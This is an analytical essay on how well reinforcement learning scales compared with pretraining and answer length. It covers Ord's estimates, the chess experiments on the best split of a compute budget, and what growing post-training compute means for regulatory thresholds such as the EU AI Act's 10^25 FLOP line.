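*How Well Does RL Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (October 2025), made the most detailed case that developers had already used up the inexpensive growth that the low starting point allowed. It began with two charts OpenAI had published for o1, one for more reinforcement learning and one for longer answers. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

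The slope for training is about half as steep as the slope for answer length, so training compute must grow by twice as many powers of ten for the same improvement. Ten times the reinforcement learning therefore helps about as much as answers three times as long. Ord checked this against later models. In OpenAI's charts, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to perform equally well. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5, which would fit a further tenfold increase in training.

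He then added an estimate from earlier research that 100 times the pretraining compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times the compute for answering. Put together, these would all give the same improvement:

- 100 times the pretraining compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next up to GPT-4
- 1,000 times the compute for answering
- 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning compute

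Despite these poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile while it used little compute. In Ord's example, increasing it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds about a tenth to the one-time cost of training, whereas getting the same improvement from longer answers would triple the cost of every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training cost had at most doubled, and that another millionfold increase was not feasible.

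That millionfold figure is hard to reconcile with a start at 1%, since post-training could then grow only a hundredfold before the two stages used equal compute. Ord is probably counting from a much lower point. His 10,000-fold increase for o3 starts from an early checkpoint of o1, partway through training, rather than from the finished RLHF run of an older chatbot.

Ord also argues that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer answers, about 30 times as long in one of his examples. Epoch AI instead divides the gain evenly between training and longer answers. The two accounts partly overlap, because a model without reasoning training gains little from writing more. Ord calls the ability to use long answers perhaps the most important legacy of reinforcement learning.

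Ord's arithmetic on cost is hard to dispute, but his conclusion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence has held up less well. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's models gave that impression at the time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training. Pretraining then picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement.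 This is possible because the test data is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, but Anthropic's loss also fell much faster in 2026.

Ord's slopes also describe a fixed method applied to particular base models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan believes a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, because algorithms are improving so fast. If so, the next large gain from reinforcement learning may not take a million times as much compute.

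The history of capability scores gives some support to each side. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The suggested cause is that each company had started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. That fits Ord's view that the change happens once per developer. But the faster pace continued after each speedup, whereas a one-time increase in compute should produce a jump and then a return to the old pace.

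### The best split between the two stages

Ord's figures can be turned around to ask how a developer should divide a fixed budget. Suppose a score rises by a points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute P and by b points for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute R:

score = a log P + b log R + constant

Suppose a model's score rises by a with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, P, and by b with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, R. An extra FLOP then adds an amount proportional to a/P in pretraining and b/R in reinforcement learning. The best split makes these equal, so R/P = b/a. By Ord's estimates, a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute helps as much as a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. That makes a three times b, so post-training should use about 33% as much compute as pretraining. A figure of 1%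 would be best only if a tenfold increase in pretraining helped 100 times as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Even very poor returns from reinforcement learning therefore justify far more than 1%, as long as the score keeps rising with the logarithm of compute.

In July 2026, Shen and colleagues tested how best to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used chess because trying many splits on large language models would cost too much. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible moves, and applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move in the solution was correct. For four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, they started reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and looked for the best result at each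 total compute budget.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32% of the total, or about 5% to 47% of pretraining compute. A model with little pretraining was too weak to learn much from the puzzles. As pretraining increased, each addition helped less, and the same compute improved the model more when used for reinforcement learning.

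The team also fitted a formula to the results:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log R − log R₀)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and R₀ a fixed reference amount of compute. A lower loss raises the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning, and more pretraining tokens make the score climb faster as reinforcement learning continues. The simple calculation above and Ord's both leave out the second effect. Shen and colleagues used the formula to search over compute splits they had not tried in training. They estimated that the best share for reinforcement learning was roughly 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These amounts equal 25% and 39% of pretraining compute, on either side of the 33% that Ord's estimates imply.

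The agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence. The formula covers budgets only up to 10^21 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of a frontier training run, and chess puzzles are especially well suited to automatic checking. The team repeated part of the work in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. More pretraining again led to better results and faster improvement from reinforcement learning, but the team did not search for the best split of compute between the two.

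The answer also depends on the measure of success. These fractions all apply to solving a puzzle at the first attempt. When the models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger ones, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to choose a correct move that it had almost never chosen before, but it also strengthened the model's preference for wrong moves.

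### Whether one percent was ever a mistake

One percent was probably enough compute for preference training. The calculation above holds only if the score keeps rising with more training, but under a learned reward model, quality peaks and then falls. After that peak, additional compute is better used on something other than more RLHF. Experiments since 2023 suggest that developers could have improved results with better labels and larger reward models, but that doesn't mean they trained too briefly.

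For mathematics and programming, post-training's share of training compute was too low at some point before September 2024. Answers in these fields were just as easy to check in 2022. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, while o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by spending o1's extra compute on more pretraining for GPT-4o. A developer who had known o1's training method earlier could have achieved o1's improvement with less than 10% more training compute.

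It is harder to say when the method would first have worked. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning improved weakly pretrained models only a little, and a base model that never reaches a right answer has nothing to learn from. GPT-3 may have been too weak, but GPT-4 may have been strong enough, and OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. Developers lacked a recipe for training such models, and putting more compute into their existing recipe would not have made up for that. They also had a commercial reason to hesitate, since answers 30 times as long cost roughly 30 times as much to serve.

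### Rules based on training compute

Governments wrote several rules on the assumption that training compute indicates what a model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which gives its developer extra duties. Epoch AI writes that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the Act. The table shows the compute a regulator would miss by counting only pretraining.

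| Post-training share of pretraining FLOP | Pretraining FLOP at which the total reaches 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| 100% | 5 × 10^24 |
| 1,000% | 9.1 × 10^23 |

If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, leaving it out affects only models very close to the threshold, and the error is far smaller than the uncertainty in any compute estimate. If post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, a model could reach the threshold with half the pretraining compute that the rule seems to require.

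The Act includes post-training, since its preamble lists fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data alongside pretraining. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. For Phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, which is unusually high. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not count synthetic data. Epoch AI says such rules also tend to miss other compute, including that used to train reward models and the larger "teacher" models that smaller ones learn from.

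Post-training's growing share of compute also affects companies that adapt other developers' models. The European Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the original model's training compute. Before reasoning models, post-training typically used so little compute that almost no company would have come close to this threshold. Nvidia's reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1, for example, took about 0.4%. A run like Composer 1.5's, which used more compute than the pretraining of its base model, could easily exceed the threshold if the base model came from another company.

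A total that counts every FLOP still treats them all as equal. If o1 took a tenth more compute than GPT-4o but performed like a model with nine times the pretraining, a threshold on total compute would barely distinguish them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a limit on pretraining loss as a shared basis for safety standards, but that limit has the same weakness to a greater degree. Kaplan objects that it would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable.

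Better algorithms also weaken compute thresholds, however compute is split between training stages. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that even with reinforcement learning included. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25. On LessWrong, backslashN raises a more worrying problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, which is that clusters too small to be monitored may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

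Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. A threshold can therefore identify models to examine more closely, and tests of the finished models can then establish what they can do.
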